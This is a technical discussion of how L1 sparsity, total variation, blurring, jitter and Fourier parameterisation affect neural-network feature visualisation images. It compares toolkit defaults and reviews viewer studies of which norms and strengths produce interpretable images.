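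Taking the absolute value protects pixels that lower the activation as well as those that raise it. Blanking a pixel that lowers the activation would raise it, but Yosinski and colleagues reasoned that gradient ascent already corrects such pixels, and that blanking them could mean a large jump outside the region where the linear approximation is accurate. They preferred to remove only pixels "deemed not to matter".

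The estimate is least reliable where the activation levels off. Suppose a unit's activation rises with a pixel's value until the pixel reaches 1, then stays constant. If the pixel is at 3, the gradient is zero, so the estimated contribution is also zero, even though setting the pixel to zero would remove all of the activation. The operator may therefore set the pixel to zero, where the gradient is no longer zero, and the search then starts to increase the pixel again.

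Even the exact calculation can misjudge pixels, because it removes them one at a time. If either of two pixels is enough to activate the unit, removing one changes nothing, so both count as unimportant and the operator may remove them together.

Yosinski and colleagues varied the strength of each operator separately and found that strong clipping of either kind made the images harder to interpret. Too much L2 decay could make the optimisation fail.

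### Why a weight does not transfer

The effect of an L1 weight depends on the rest of the program. The default weight in tf-keras-vis, a toolkit for Keras networks, is 0.3 (*Source code for tf_keras_vis.activation_maximization*), six times the 0.05 in Lucid's notebook. However, its penalty is much weaker for each pixel, because tf-keras-vis divides the L1 norm by the number of colour values (*Source code for tf_keras_vis.activation_maximization.regularizers*), whereas Lucid adds up the distances.

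The defaults in tf-keras-vis are tuned for VGG16, which normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. Changing one value by one grey level changes the penalty by 0.3/150,528, or about 0.000002. In Lucid's notebook, one grey level is 1/255 of the range and changes the penalty by about 0.0002, roughly a hundred times as much. Lucid maximises its total, so its penalties have negative weights, while tf-keras-vis minimises a loss in which they have positive weights. A negative weight copied from Lucid into tf-keras-vis would therefore reward distance from the baseline.

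Averaging seems safer because it keeps the total penalty independent of image size. An older toolkit, keras-vis, normalises its penalties for this reason, according to its documentation. Whether averaging also keeps the penalty in balance with the activation depends on the target.

- When the target is a channel's mean activation, doubling the width and height of the image gives the channel about four times as many positions. Each pixel still influences about the same number of them, so its gradient falls to about a quarter. An averaged L1 penalty weakens by the same factor, but a summed one becomes four times too strong.
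- When the target is a single neuron, a larger image leaves the gradient of the pixels that the neuron depends on unchanged. A summed penalty keeps its balance, and an averaged one becomes four times too weak.

Lucid's notebook combines a channel mean with a summed L1 term, so the L1 weight of 0.05 suits the 64-pixel image and would need to be about 0.0125 at 128 pixels.

Multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten has the same effect on the best image as dividing the penalty weight λ by ten. Since activation levels differ between layers and between channels, the same λ can blank one unit's image completely and leave another's background full. The keras-vis guide *What is Activation Maximization?* says that the activation term typically bounces up and down when the penalties dominate it. It advises setting all penalty weights to zero and then slowly raising the one for total variation.

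### Colours that cost nothing

An L1 term does not penalise pixels at the baseline colour. If a unit responds to a grey elephant and the baseline is mid-grey, the elephant's flanks may be the same colour as the empty background. The network still receives the grey pixels, but a viewer cannot tell which of them matter. The contribution operator has the same problem, because it estimates a contribution of zero for any pixel at zero, whatever its gradient.

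The baseline also affects which colours are penalised most. With a baseline of 0.5, black and white pixels receive the same penalty. The penalty in tf-keras-vis measures distance from zero, and the toolkit's default output range runs from 0 to 255. Black therefore receives no penalty and white receives the largest, which favours bright marks on a dark ground. For a unit that detects dark pupils in pale eyes, this would penalise the area around the pupil but not the pupil itself.

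A similar choice arises in attribution, which measures how much each part of a given image contributed to a network's output. According to *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch*, the baseline expresses the absence of a feature and must be chosen carefully. Common options include black, white and the average of the two. Running the search with two baselines is a simple check, since a part that disappears under only one of them has probably merged with the background.

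Mid-grey is also not necessarily neutral to the network. According to the documentation of Lucent, a PyTorch counterpart of Lucid, the original InceptionV1 takes values from −117 to 138, so Lucent converts pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to that range. A baseline of 0.5 therefore reaches the network as 10.5. An input of zero corresponds to a pixel value of about 0.46, a slightly darker grey.

In tf-keras-vis, the returned image can also look sparser than the image that produced the activation. The toolkit clips values to the range 0 to 255 only in the image it returns, and the optimisation continues with the unclipped values. A value of −40 therefore affects the activation and adds to the penalty, but it appears as 0 in the returned image, the same as a blank pixel.

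### The target and the storage format

An L1 penalty does not stop the search from filling the image with copies of a pattern. In the code of the library visual, a channel objective is the mean over the channel's whole map. Suppose one copy of a pattern raises this mean by 0.5 and adds 0.3 to the penalty, for a net gain of 0.2. A second copy that does not overlap the first brings about the same net gain, and so does each further copy until the frame is full. The penalty can clear the gaps between copies, but the result is still a repeated texture.

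A neuron objective targets one position in the feature map, which in Lucent is the central one by default. Pixels outside the neuron's receptive field get no gradient from the activation, so any L1 penalty pulls them to the baseline. The choice of target may therefore be why an image shows a single object on a blank background. Comparisons of penalties need to use the same kind of target.

The storage format matters because many programs adjust an image's Fourier coefficients rather than its pixels. Each coefficient sets the strength of a wave that runs across the whole frame. For an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, a program can instead store their mean m and half their difference d, so that x₁ = m + d and x₂ = m − d. The sparse image (1, 0) then has m = 0.5 and d = 0.5, and the uniform image (1, 1) has m = 1 and d = 0. An L1 penalty on the pixels is 1 for the sparse image and 2 for the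 uniform one, but an L1 penalty on the stored numbers is 1 for both. An L1 penalty on Fourier coefficients favours images made of few waves, and such images usually fill the frame.

A program can avoid this by converting the coefficients to pixels before it computes the penalty. The objective is then correct but harder to optimise, because clearing one pixel without disturbing the others requires a coordinated change to many coefficients. Soft thresholding the coefficients would remove waves from the image instead of clearing individual pixels. Lucid's notebook turns Fourier storage off for its L1 example. Its later examples use Fourier storage, add random transformations and omit the L1 term.

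### Uses on brain recordings, brain scans and learnt features

Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021), in *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, used an L1 penalty to visualise features of a network that classifies electrical brain recordings as male or female. The input has one row per scalp electrode and one column per time point. The researchers tried different settings in tf-keras-vis before choosing L1, total variation and jitter. They stopped after 400 iterations because further ones changed little. They did not report the penalty weights.

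They synthesised 20 samples for each of the two outputs. The male samples had a peak at 7 to 8 Hz, and the female ones did not. Zero is a natural baseline for such recordings because it corresponds to a flat signal. Total variation is more problematic because it penalises differences between neighbouring moments. These differences are larger for fast waves than for slow waves of the same height, so the penalty weakens fast rhythms. The toolkit also treats the array as an image, so it smooths across electrodes that are neighbours in the list but may not be neighbours on the scalp. This smoothing makes the overall shape of the synthesised spectra hard to interpret, but it does not readily explain on its own why only one output had a peak, since both had the same penalties.

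Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, studied networks trained on brain MRI scans. One network classified sex, and two others detected artificial lesions, either blurred discs or sharp-edged squares. The researchers maximised f(x) − λR(x) with λ = 10 throughout. The images for the lesion networks showed the lesions' shapes, but those for the sex classifier remained hard to interpret.

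The paper does not make clear what its L1 term acts on. The formula makes R a function of the image x, which suggests pixels, but the text describes R as the absolute value of "the encoded output". The paper does not define that phrase, and its classifiers have no separate encoder. The phrase is very unlikely to mean the target's own activation, because f − 10|f| is highest when f is zero, so maximising it would favour an inactive unit. The paper also does not specify whether R is a sum or a mean. If R is computed over the pixels of a 140 by 192 slice, the sum is 26,880 times the mean.

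Eitel and colleagues found that some images stayed almost uniform, and suggest that this may be a sign of a network with more parameters than it needs. If the L1 term acts on pixels, a penalty stronger than the unit's gradient would also keep an image almost uniform. They compared many transformations and smoothing methods but never changed λ, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and the study is poor evidence for or against pixel sparsity. Their "jitter" changes the image's brightness, whereas the term usually means random shifts, which they call "translation".

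*SALVE*, from December 2025, applies its L1 term to an autoencoder's code rather than to pixels. The autoencoder is a small network that re-encodes a classifier's activations and reconstructs them. During its training, the L1 term makes most entries of the code small or zero for any given photograph, with a weight of 0.001 for the convolutional classifier and 0.01 for the transformer. When *SALVE* synthesises an image for one entry of the code, it penalises the pixels with squared L2 and total variation terms, whose weights are unreported. Neither term tends to set weak pixels to zero. *SALVE* also pads the image at each step with a border of value 0.5, although the L2 term's baseline is zero.

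### What current toolkits do by default

tf-keras-vis is the only main toolkit that still applies an L1 pixel penalty by default. Its default settings are 200 steps, an L1 weight of 0.3, a total variation weight of 1, jitter of up to 4 pixels and slight rotation. It uses RMSprop with a learning rate of 1 and a slowly updated average of squared gradients. If the size of a value's gradient stays constant, each of the last steps still moves that value by more than two grey levels, so an L1 term will leave many background pixels near zero rather than exactly zero. Users who add the toolkit's norm penalty themselves without specifying p get L2.

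The older keras-vis also applies a norm penalty by default, but with p = 6, so it does not make the image sparse. Lucid offers an L1 term but does not apply it by default. According to its project page, Lucid does not support TensorFlow 2 and relies on volunteers for maintenance. Lucent's documented objectives include neither L1 nor total variation, so anyone repeating the notebook's recipe in Lucent has to write both.

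Xplique, another toolkit for explaining networks, shows the same shift away from pixel penalties. The examples on its *Feature Visualization* page use no norm penalty, and the page recommends working in the frequency domain. *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)* documents a newer Xplique function with settings for noise and for the number and size of random crops, but none for a norm penalty.

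## Why a blank background helps the viewer, and why smoothness is needed as well

Without a sparsity penalty, weak patterns cover most of a synthesised image, and a viewer has to judge which parts matter for the unit's activation. If an L1 penalty is stronger than the gradient for the background pixels but weaker than the gradient for the object's pixels, it returns the background to the baseline and leaves the object.

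A blank background gives the object an edge. Suppose the four pixels of the earlier linear unit lie at increasing distances from the middle of the image, with the largest weight in the middle. Under a squared L2 penalty the pattern fades gradually, whereas soft thresholding with λ = 0.75 ends it after the third pixel. The viewer can then see where the object is and how far it extends, and can compare its outline with those of familiar things.

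Where the pattern ends depends on the penalty as well as on the unit. With λ = 1.5, the same pattern would stop after the second pixel. The pattern's position is informative when the target is a single neuron, but not when it is a whole channel.

### Reconstructions from a small window of features

Mahendran and Vedaldi show how blank areas can reveal which pixels a group of neurons depends on. They recorded a network's activations for a photograph of a monkey and, for each convolutional layer, kept only those in the central 5 by 5 positions of the feature map. Starting from random noise, they searched for an image that reproduced these activations. The regulariser blanked out the parts of the image that did not contribute to them.

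The network's layout limits how large the contributing area can be. In AlexNet, which has a similar design, a neuron in the third convolutional layer has a theoretical receptive field of 99 by 99 pixels, and neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, so five positions in a row cover 99 + 4 × 16 = 163 pixels. In the fifth layer, five positions cover 227 pixels, the full width of the input to many versions of this network. In some reconstructions, the visible content covered a much smaller area than the theoretical maximum.

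One likely reason is that pixels at the edge of a receptive field have fewer paths to the neuron. With two layers of three-pixel-wide filters, a neuron depends on five adjacent pixels, which have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to it. The outer pixels usually affect the neuron only weakly.

The experiment supports the idea that blank areas help locate a pattern, but it is not evidence for L1 in particular. The regulariser combined the sixth-power norm with a smoothness penalty. Pixels outside the theoretical area have no effect on the chosen activations, so many penalties would clear them. The sixth-power norm has little effect on faint pixels, so the smoothness penalty probably did most of the clearing. Inside the theoretical area, where some pixels have a weak influence, neither term sets values exactly to the baseline. The apparent boundary there also depends on the penalty weights.

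### What research on clutter suggests

Studies of human vision suggest that a blank background should help. Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, cut objects out of photographs and placed them on a white background, in a fitting scene or in an unfitting scene. They showed people each image for 32 milliseconds, then a masking image, and asked them to choose the object from 27 options. People made the fewest errors with white backgrounds and the most with unfitting scenes.

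The convolutional networks in the same study, however, recognised objects in fitting scenes at least as well as on a white background. Removing the surroundings can therefore make an object easier for a person to recognise without making it easier for a network.

*Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human* reports that people also respond more slowly to objects on natural backgrounds than on plain ones. The paper suggests that the extra time goes into figure–ground separation, in which the visual system works out which contours belong to the object. This may be harder in a synthesised image because its object is often incomplete or distorted. People can do very badly with degraded images. In *Motion Parallax Improves Object Recognition in the Presence of Clutter*, more than 80% of objects had recognition rates below 20% when they appeared among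 clutter in images of only 20 by 20 pixels.

Some busy backgrounds are more harmful than others. In *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization*, people decided whether a picture contained an animal. They recognised 75% of the animals on noisy backgrounds, with a median response time of 528 milliseconds, and 68% in real scenes, with a median of 544 milliseconds. Noise was no worse than a real scene, but this comparison does not include a blank background.

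These studies make the explanation plausible, but none of them tested synthesised images. The background of an unpenalised synthesised image can contain speckle and faint pieces of other objects. The studies do not show how much either would disturb a viewer, or therefore how much a blank background would help.

### The same L1 cost for a line and for scattered dots

A blank background helps only if the remaining pixels form a pattern that a person can recognise, and the L1 norm does not depend on where those pixels are. In each of the two images below, four pixels differ from the baseline by 1.

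```
line             scattered dots
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
. . . . . .      . # . # . .
. # # # # .      . . . . . .
. . . . . .      . . # . . .
. . . . . .      . . . . # .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
```

On a background of zeros, a horizontal line of four pixels with value 1 has an L1 norm of 4, and so do four isolated one-pixel dots with the same value. If the unit responds slightly more to the dots, an L1 penalty will not prevent the search from choosing them. A penalty on the differences between neighbouring pixels distinguishes the two images. Each pixel in the line differs from the pixels above and below it, and each end pixel also differs from the one beside it that is outside the line, giving ten differences of 1. Each isolated dot differs from all four of its neighbours, giving sixteen.

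| Pattern | L1 norm | Absolute differences, summed | Squared differences, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of four pixels at 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Four scattered dots at 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Block of 2 by 2 pixels at 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Line two pixels thick, eight pixels at 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The last two rows show the drawback of such a penalty. It is lower for a compact block than for a thin line, and lowest for a thick, faint line. If a unit detects thin lines, a strong smoothness penalty will misrepresent what it detects.

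An L1 penalty can even accentuate high-frequency patterns. A strided convolution can give some pixels four times the gradient of others for reasons unrelated to the image's content. In a small neighbourhood, the gradients might be 4, 2, 2 and 1, repeating across the image. Soft thresholding with λ = 0.75 raises the ratio between the strongest and weakest pixels from 4:1 to 13:1. With λ = 3, only one pixel in four remains, so a smooth area becomes a regular grid of dots.

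### Total variation and its spikes

Total variation is the usual penalty on differences between neighbours. Mahendran and Vedaldi use a version with an adjustable exponent β. For one colour it is

R(x) = 1/(HWV^β) · Σ [(x(v, u+1) − x(v, u))² + (x(v+1, u) − x(v, u))²]^(β/2)

Here v and u are the row and column, H and W are the image's height and width, and V is a typical size for the differences. Standard total variation has β = 1. The table adds up horizontal and vertical differences separately, which makes the arithmetic easier and leads to the same conclusions.

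With β = 1, total variation is a sparsity penalty on the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of on pixel values. It can make many neighbouring pixels exactly equal, which produces flat patches with sharp borders. As Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) note in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, the derivative of total variation is undefined wherever the image is flat, so programs add a small constant to the formula or use a special algorithm. L1 has the same difficulty at the baseline.

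Adding total variation to an L1 penalty makes the gradient needed to move a pixel off the baseline depend on the pixel's neighbours. Let λ be the weight of the L1 term and μ the weight of the summed absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Moving a blank pixel with four blank neighbours creates four differences, so its gradient must exceed λ + 4μ. If one neighbour is already part of the pattern, moving the pixel towards that neighbour's value reduces one difference and increases three, so the threshold falls to λ + 2μ. With two such neighbours it is λ, and with four it is λ − 4μ, which may be negative. The combined penalty therefore suppresses isolated dots and fills holes in the pattern.

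However, standard total variation (β = 1) can also produce isolated spikes. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw them when they used it to reconstruct a photograph of a spoonbill from a network layer. The spikes occur where the network samples the image, and two properties of the penalty explain them.

Along a single row, the penalty for a change does not depend on how sharp it is. A rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether it happens in one jump or in four steps of 0.25. In two dimensions, a sharp change with a short boundary has a smaller penalty than a gradual one that spreads over a wider area. If a single pixel has the value 1 and all others are 0, the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels add up to 4. Raising the pixel's four neighbours to 0.25 would soften the spike but increase the total to 6, with four differences of 0.75 and twelve of 0.25.

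A larger exponent favours the softened version instead, because it penalises large jumps more than proportionally. With β = 2, the penalty is still 4 for the isolated spike, but 4 × 0.75² + 12 × 0.25² = 3 for the softened version. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions, the spikes disappeared with exponents of 1.5 and 2, though the image became blurrier. Exponents below 1 often better match the differences between neighbouring pixels in natural images, but they make the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2 for their main experiments.

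### Blurring the image

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its surroundings. The image can be described as a sum of waves, where x̂(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω, in radians per pixel. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies x̂(ω) by exp(−σ²|ω|²/2). With σ = 1 pixel, a wave that repeats every 20 pixels loses about 5% of its strength, and one that repeats every 4 pixels loses about 71%. If the program blurs after every step, the 4-pixel wave can persist only if the activation's gradient keeps rebuilding it.

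*Feature Visualization* points out that this is equivalent to an L2 penalty whose strength depends on frequency:

R(x) = Σ_ω k(ω) · |x̂(ω)|²

One gradient step of size η on this penalty multiplies x̂(ω) by 1 − 2ηk(ω). Setting that factor equal to the blur's gives

k(ω) = [1 − exp(−σ²|ω|²/2)]/(2η) ≈ σ²|ω|²/(4η)

The approximation holds for low frequencies or a narrow blur. The weight then grows with the square of the frequency, so the penalty is proportional to the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Baust and colleagues derive the same result differently. Blurring after each step is therefore close to penalising total variation with β = 2.

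Blurring leaves the average colour unchanged, so a faint, even tint across the background remains. Blurring also weakens real edges, which consist partly of high-frequency waves. A bilateral filter, which averages mainly over pixels of similar colour, preserves edges better.

Some programs blur only the gradient before adding it to the image. This blurs each contribution once, whereas blurring the image blurs early contributions again at every later step. Baust and colleagues compared both methods for the "king crab" output of the classifier VGG19. Blurring only the gradient produced just fine details, while blurring the image also produced coarse structures. Some of those images also contained people in the background holding the crab, so smoothing had made the background coherent but had not cleared it.

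### Jitter

With jitter, the program shifts the image by a random amount before each forward pass. The search then maximises the average activation over the shifts:

E_τ[a(shift(x, τ))] − R(x)

Here τ is the random shift and E_τ is the average over it. The program uses one new shift per step rather than computing this average each time, so the gradients average out over the search.

For a linear unit, averaging over shifts of the image has the same effect as averaging the shifted weights. Take a unit whose weights alternate between 4 and −4 along one row and equal 1 in a broad patch elsewhere. An L1 penalty with λ = 2 keeps the stripes and blanks the patch. If the program shifts the image sideways by 0 or 1 pixel with equal probability, each 4 averages with a neighbouring −4 and the stripes cancel, except at the ends of the row. Inside the patch the average is still 1. An L1 penalty with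 λ = 0.5 now keeps the patch and removes most of the stripes.

Jitter can therefore correct one of the main weaknesses of an L1 penalty, because it lowers the gradient of fine patterns that would otherwise pass the threshold. A fine pattern survives only if the unit responds to it at several positions. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves a related result for maps that show which pixels matter in a given image. Taking the gradient amplifies high frequencies in these maps, and averaging over random perturbations reduces them.

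Mahendran and Vedaldi set the range of jitter's shifts to about a quarter of the spacing between the layer's receptive fields. Jitter gave larger and crisper structures for AlexNet's "tree frog" output. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, also found that jitter gives crisp images, but that unnatural colours and repeated fragments of objects remain. Jitter doesn't remove an even tint either, because a uniform colour looks the same when shifted.

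### Fourier parameterisation

A program can also store the image as wave strengths and scale them so that high frequencies change more slowly. If z(ω) is the stored number, the image's wave has the strength

x̂(ω) = z(ω)/|ω|

*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* uses nearly this rule, with a lower limit on the frequency to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the activation has the same gradient for a wave that repeats every 2 pixels and one that repeats every 20. The factor 1/|ω| applies once when the program computes the gradient for z and again when it converts z back into an image. A plain gradient step therefore changes the coarse wave 100 times as much as the fine one. The optimiser Adam rescales each stored number's gradient to a similar size, which removes one of the two factors and leaves a ratio of about 10.

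The scaling changes the path of the search but does not penalise high frequencies. As *Feature Visualization* explains, high-frequency patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pushing towards them. The scaling may lead the search to a different local maximum, and the article does not settle whether the scaling only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. In practice, the scaling reduced high-frequency patterns even without any other regularisers.

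The frequency scaling is essential. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write that storing the image in Fourier form inherently suppresses high-frequency artefacts, but their printed algorithm has no frequency scaling. An unscaled Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, so plain gradient steps from the same starting image would produce the same images as steps on the pixels. If their program follows the printed algorithm, the improvement must come mainly from the random shifts, scalings and rotations it also applies.

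### How much is due to sparsity

The available comparisons suggest that smoothness contributes more than sparsity. Nguyen and colleagues obtained fairly good images with total variation alone and saw no improvement when they added jitter. They judged these images better than those from three earlier methods, including the one by Yosinski and colleagues, which clips pixels in some settings. A blur that weakened during the search worked as well as total variation when combined with jitter. They found that very strong smoothing tends to produce a single, blurry object in the centre, so smoothness can provide some of the separation between object and background that people might attribute to sparsity. However, the researchers judged their own images, and the methods differed in several respects.

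*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) comes closer to testing sparsity but doesn't isolate its effect. One set of images uses only L2 decay. Another adds a slight blur and clipping by norm at the 20th percentile, which the paper calls "pseudo-L1-regularization". Any difference between the two sets could come from the blur, the clipping or both.

Recent recipes produce recognisable images without an L1 penalty on pixels, though each limits high frequencies in at least one way. The images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 steps with Fourier storage, two rounds of jitter, and slight scaling and rotation. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* adds squared total variation and noise that fades during the search. *SALVE* combines squared L2 and total variation terms with random transformations. Szokalski and Modrzejewski use an L1 penalty only to keep the mean and spread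 of their compressed code close to normal values.

A related method shows why a penalty on size needs help. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest part of a photograph whose removal lowers a class score. They optimise a mask m, which is 1 where the photograph stays intact and 0 where they delete it, by minimising

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(Φ(x₀; m))

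Here x₀ is the photograph, Φ deletes the masked parts and f is the class score. They found that this search strongly tended to produce artefacts. In one example it drew sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting the maypole that the network had recognised. They added total variation and jitter, and enlarged the mask from a low-resolution version so that it could not contain fine detail. Their listed parameters for the maypole example already include a total-variation term, so that term alone was not enough. They also preferred to delete regions by blurring them, because filling them with noise or a constant colour makes sharp artefacts easier to create.

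*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) lists few masked pixels and connected zones as separate criteria for this method. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a successor method fixes the mask's area in advance, which avoids the sensitivity to λ. Smoothness probably matters at least as much in activation maximisation, which has to create the pattern itself rather than select parts of an existing photograph, as a mask does.

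A penalty on pixel values can remove a faint, even tint far from the object. The other methods leave it because it has no high frequencies, hardly any differences between neighbours and the same effect after a small shift. Lucid's notebook uses weights of 0.05 for L1 and 0.25 for total variation. The estimates here assume that total variation means the sum of absolute differences, and they ignore the blur term. An isolated pixel needs a gradient above 0.05 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.05 to leave the baseline, and total variation accounts for 1.00 of that. For a square patch n pixels wide at a distance of 1 from the baseline, the L1 penalty is 0.05n² and the total-variation penalty is 0.25 × 4n = n. The two are equal when the patch is 20 pixels wide, almost a third of the width of the 64-pixel image. Total variation is therefore the main penalty on specks and small patches, while L1 is the main penalty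 on broad areas.

Measuring each penalty's contribution would require synthesising images for the same units from the same starting noise with neither penalty, each one alone, and both. The images would also have to reach the same activations, since stronger penalties may make an image look cleaner while weakening the pattern. None of the works compared here does this. In practice, the evidence favours controlling high frequencies first, then adding an L1 penalty if broad, faint areas still obscure the object.

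## What viewers prefer when norms and strengths are compared

Researchers have mostly judged these penalties by looking at their own images. Only a few studies have asked other people to compare norms or strengths, and there appears to be no controlled viewer test of an L1 penalty alone on images synthesised from noise. The closest evidence comes from studies of altered or reconstructed photographs. Other viewer studies address different questions. *VITAL* (2025) compares whole visualisation methods, using 58 participants, while *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) test whether people can predict a unit's response.

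### Three norms on altered photographs

Boreiko and colleagues made the only direct comparison of norms, using photographs they had changed until a classifier assigned them to another class. Their 18 volunteers were all machine-learning researchers who did not work on such images and had not seen these before. For each of 94 cases, the volunteers saw three versions, made with L1, L1.5 and L2 budgets. They marked which versions looked realistic, which contained meaningful features of the new class, and which showed subtle but understandable changes. They could mark several versions or none.

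| Versions marked as | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Containing meaningful features | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

L1 came last on every question. L1.5 led L2 by 4.4 percentage points on realism (p = 0.02) and by 7.6 on subtlety (p = 0.00005), but the two were almost level on meaningful features (p = 0.6). These p-values, reported by Boreiko and colleagues, match a test that treats about 1,400 answers per norm, out of a possible 1,692, as independent. Answers from the same person or about the same photograph are not independent, so the p-values are only approximate. A standard correction for asking three questions would also lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the realism result would narrowly miss it. The study gives good evidence that L1.5 changes look subtler than L2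 changes, weak evidence that they look more realistic, and no evidence that they show the new class better.

The L1 versions often contained single pixels in extreme colours because, as with the linear unit, the budget goes first to the values with the largest gradients. Boreiko and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L1 budget of 400. Moving 800 values from mid-grey to black or full brightness can use the whole budget, and 800 is about half a percent of the 150,528 colour values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The norm also treats red, green and blue as separate values. If a brown pixel with the values (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) has its largest gradient in red, it may become (1, 0.3, 0.2), a bright red dot on a brown surface.

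The size of the budget may explain part of L1's low score for meaningful features. The researchers chose budgets that usually made the classifier confident and the changes visible. The L1.5 changes had an average L2 norm of 11.0, close to the L2 budget of 12, so those two conditions were roughly comparable, but L1 is harder to match to them. When the method turned a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, the classifier's confidence in the new class was 0.94 with L1.5 and 0.99 with L2, but only 0.33 with L1. A larger budget may not solve the problem, though, because in another example with several budgets for each norm, the L1 changes were still too sparse and had unnatural colours.

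The L1 versions also hid faults in the classifier that the other norms revealed. When the target class was "granny smith", the L1.5 changes often included marks resembling text. The researchers then found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 training photographs for this class. Adding one of these watermarks to the test photographs lowered the share of the classifier's "granny smith" answers that were correct (its precision) from 61.1% to 43.8%. Changes towards "white shark" often included the bars of a diving cage. The L2 versions also showed these features, but the L1 versions did not, and had many artefacts. The researchers judged this by eye, but it suggests that the volunteers' low opinion of L1 reflected more than taste.

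A follow-up study, *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), shows that an L1 term can work well as part of a different method. It asked 20 researchers the same three questions about 44 cases. One method used a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps, with an L1 penalty on the distance from the original photograph. Participants found meaningful features in 62.0% of its images, against 48.4% for the L1.5 method, and rated 34.7% as realistic, against 24.6%. The L1.5 images scored higher for subtlety, at 50.6% against 45.0%. The generator probably prevents most isolated coloured dots, since they rarely occur in the photographs it has learnt to imitate. The study does not isolate the effect of the L1 term, because the methods differ in many other ways. The team chose the L1 term's weight of 0.15 by looking at examples with weights from 0.05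 to 0.25.

The L1.5 method scored lower for realism in the follow-up, with a budget of 150, than in the first study, where the budget was probably 50. The larger budget is only one possible reason, because the cases and competing methods also differed. A third method scored highest for realism (52.2%) but lowest for meaningful features (38.7%). It hardly changed a photograph of a siamang that it was supposed to turn into a gorilla, and 80% of participants called the result realistic. An image can therefore score high for realism while showing little of what the classifier responds to.

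### How far the result depends on the model

Boreiko and colleagues used a robust classifier, one trained to keep its answers under small worst-case changes to the input. When they applied the L1.5 method to an ordinary ResNet50, it produced high confidence in the new class, but the changes were adversarial patterns that meant nothing to a person and showed no visible features of that class. The viewer results therefore can't show which norm would work best for an ordinary network, the kind used in most of the feature visualisation work described so far.

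The ranking of L1.5 and L2 varies even among robust models. Boreiko and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses features from a separate network to compare a set of generated images with a set of real photographs. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. The researchers generated one set of images from ordinary test photographs and another from photographs unlike the training data. They averaged the two scores because a method that left ordinary test photographs unchanged would score best on the first set.

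| Robust model | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L2 changes | 27.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| The same model, then fine-tuned against L1 and L∞ changes | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

L1 has the worst score for both models. L2 is slightly better than L1.5 for the first model and slightly worse for the second, and the volunteers saw images only from the second. The paper's appendix gives L1.5 and L2 scores for three additional robust ImageNet models. L2 is better for the one trained only against L∞ changes, at 22.0 against 23.8. L1.5 is better for the two whose fine-tuning included L1 changes, at 15.1 against 15.6 and 16.3 against 19.0. The best norm may therefore depend on which changes the network was trained to resist, but this pattern comes from only five closely related models, and most of the differences are small.

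FID cannot replace viewers' judgements. With L1.5 changes to ordinary test photographs, the non-robust ResNet50 scored 9.4, close to the 8.4 of the model trained against L2 changes, even though its images showed no features of the new class. The changes were small enough that the images still looked like photographs.

The comparison also provides limited evidence about synthesis, because the norm measured distance from a photograph and unchanged pixels still showed that photograph. The volunteers therefore never saw a pattern on a blank background, although producing such images is the main reason to expect an L1 penalty to help in feature visualisation. Realism is also a strange standard for a sparse image, since few photographs show an isolated pattern on plain grey. The tendency to produce isolated, extreme pixels is more likely to carry over to synthesis, because it comes from how an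 L1 budget works, regardless of the baseline. A smoothness penalty could suppress many of these pixels, but the study did not include one.

### Three strengths on reconstructed images

Mahendran and Vedaldi asked people to compare different strengths of the same penalties. Using the reconstruction method described earlier, they worked with 25 photographs and four layers of AlexNet, from the first pooling layer to the final class scores. Their search minimised

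R(x) + C · (mismatch between the activations)

where R(x) is the sum of the penalties. A large C makes the penalties relatively weak. The study compared no regularisation (C = ∞), weak regularisation (C = 100) and strong regularisation (C = 1), which gives 300 reconstructed images in total.

The 13 participants were unfamiliar with this line of research or with computer vision in general. They saw two reconstructions of the same photograph from the same layer and chose the one "whose content is more easily understood". The pairs appeared in random order, and the researchers discarded each person's first five votes as practice. Participants preferred some regularisation to none at every layer, and they clearly favoured the strong setting for the deepest layers.

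Strong regularisation also made reconstructions from early layers match the recorded activations much less closely, but it had almost no effect on the match for deep layers. This is probably because many different images cause similar activations in a deep layer, so the search can satisfy the penalties without changing the activations much. But it also means the penalties determine more of what the viewer sees in reconstructions from deep layers. In their other AlexNet reconstructions, Mahendran and Vedaldi accordingly used stronger regularisation for deeper layers, lowering C from 300 in the early layers to 1 in the last.

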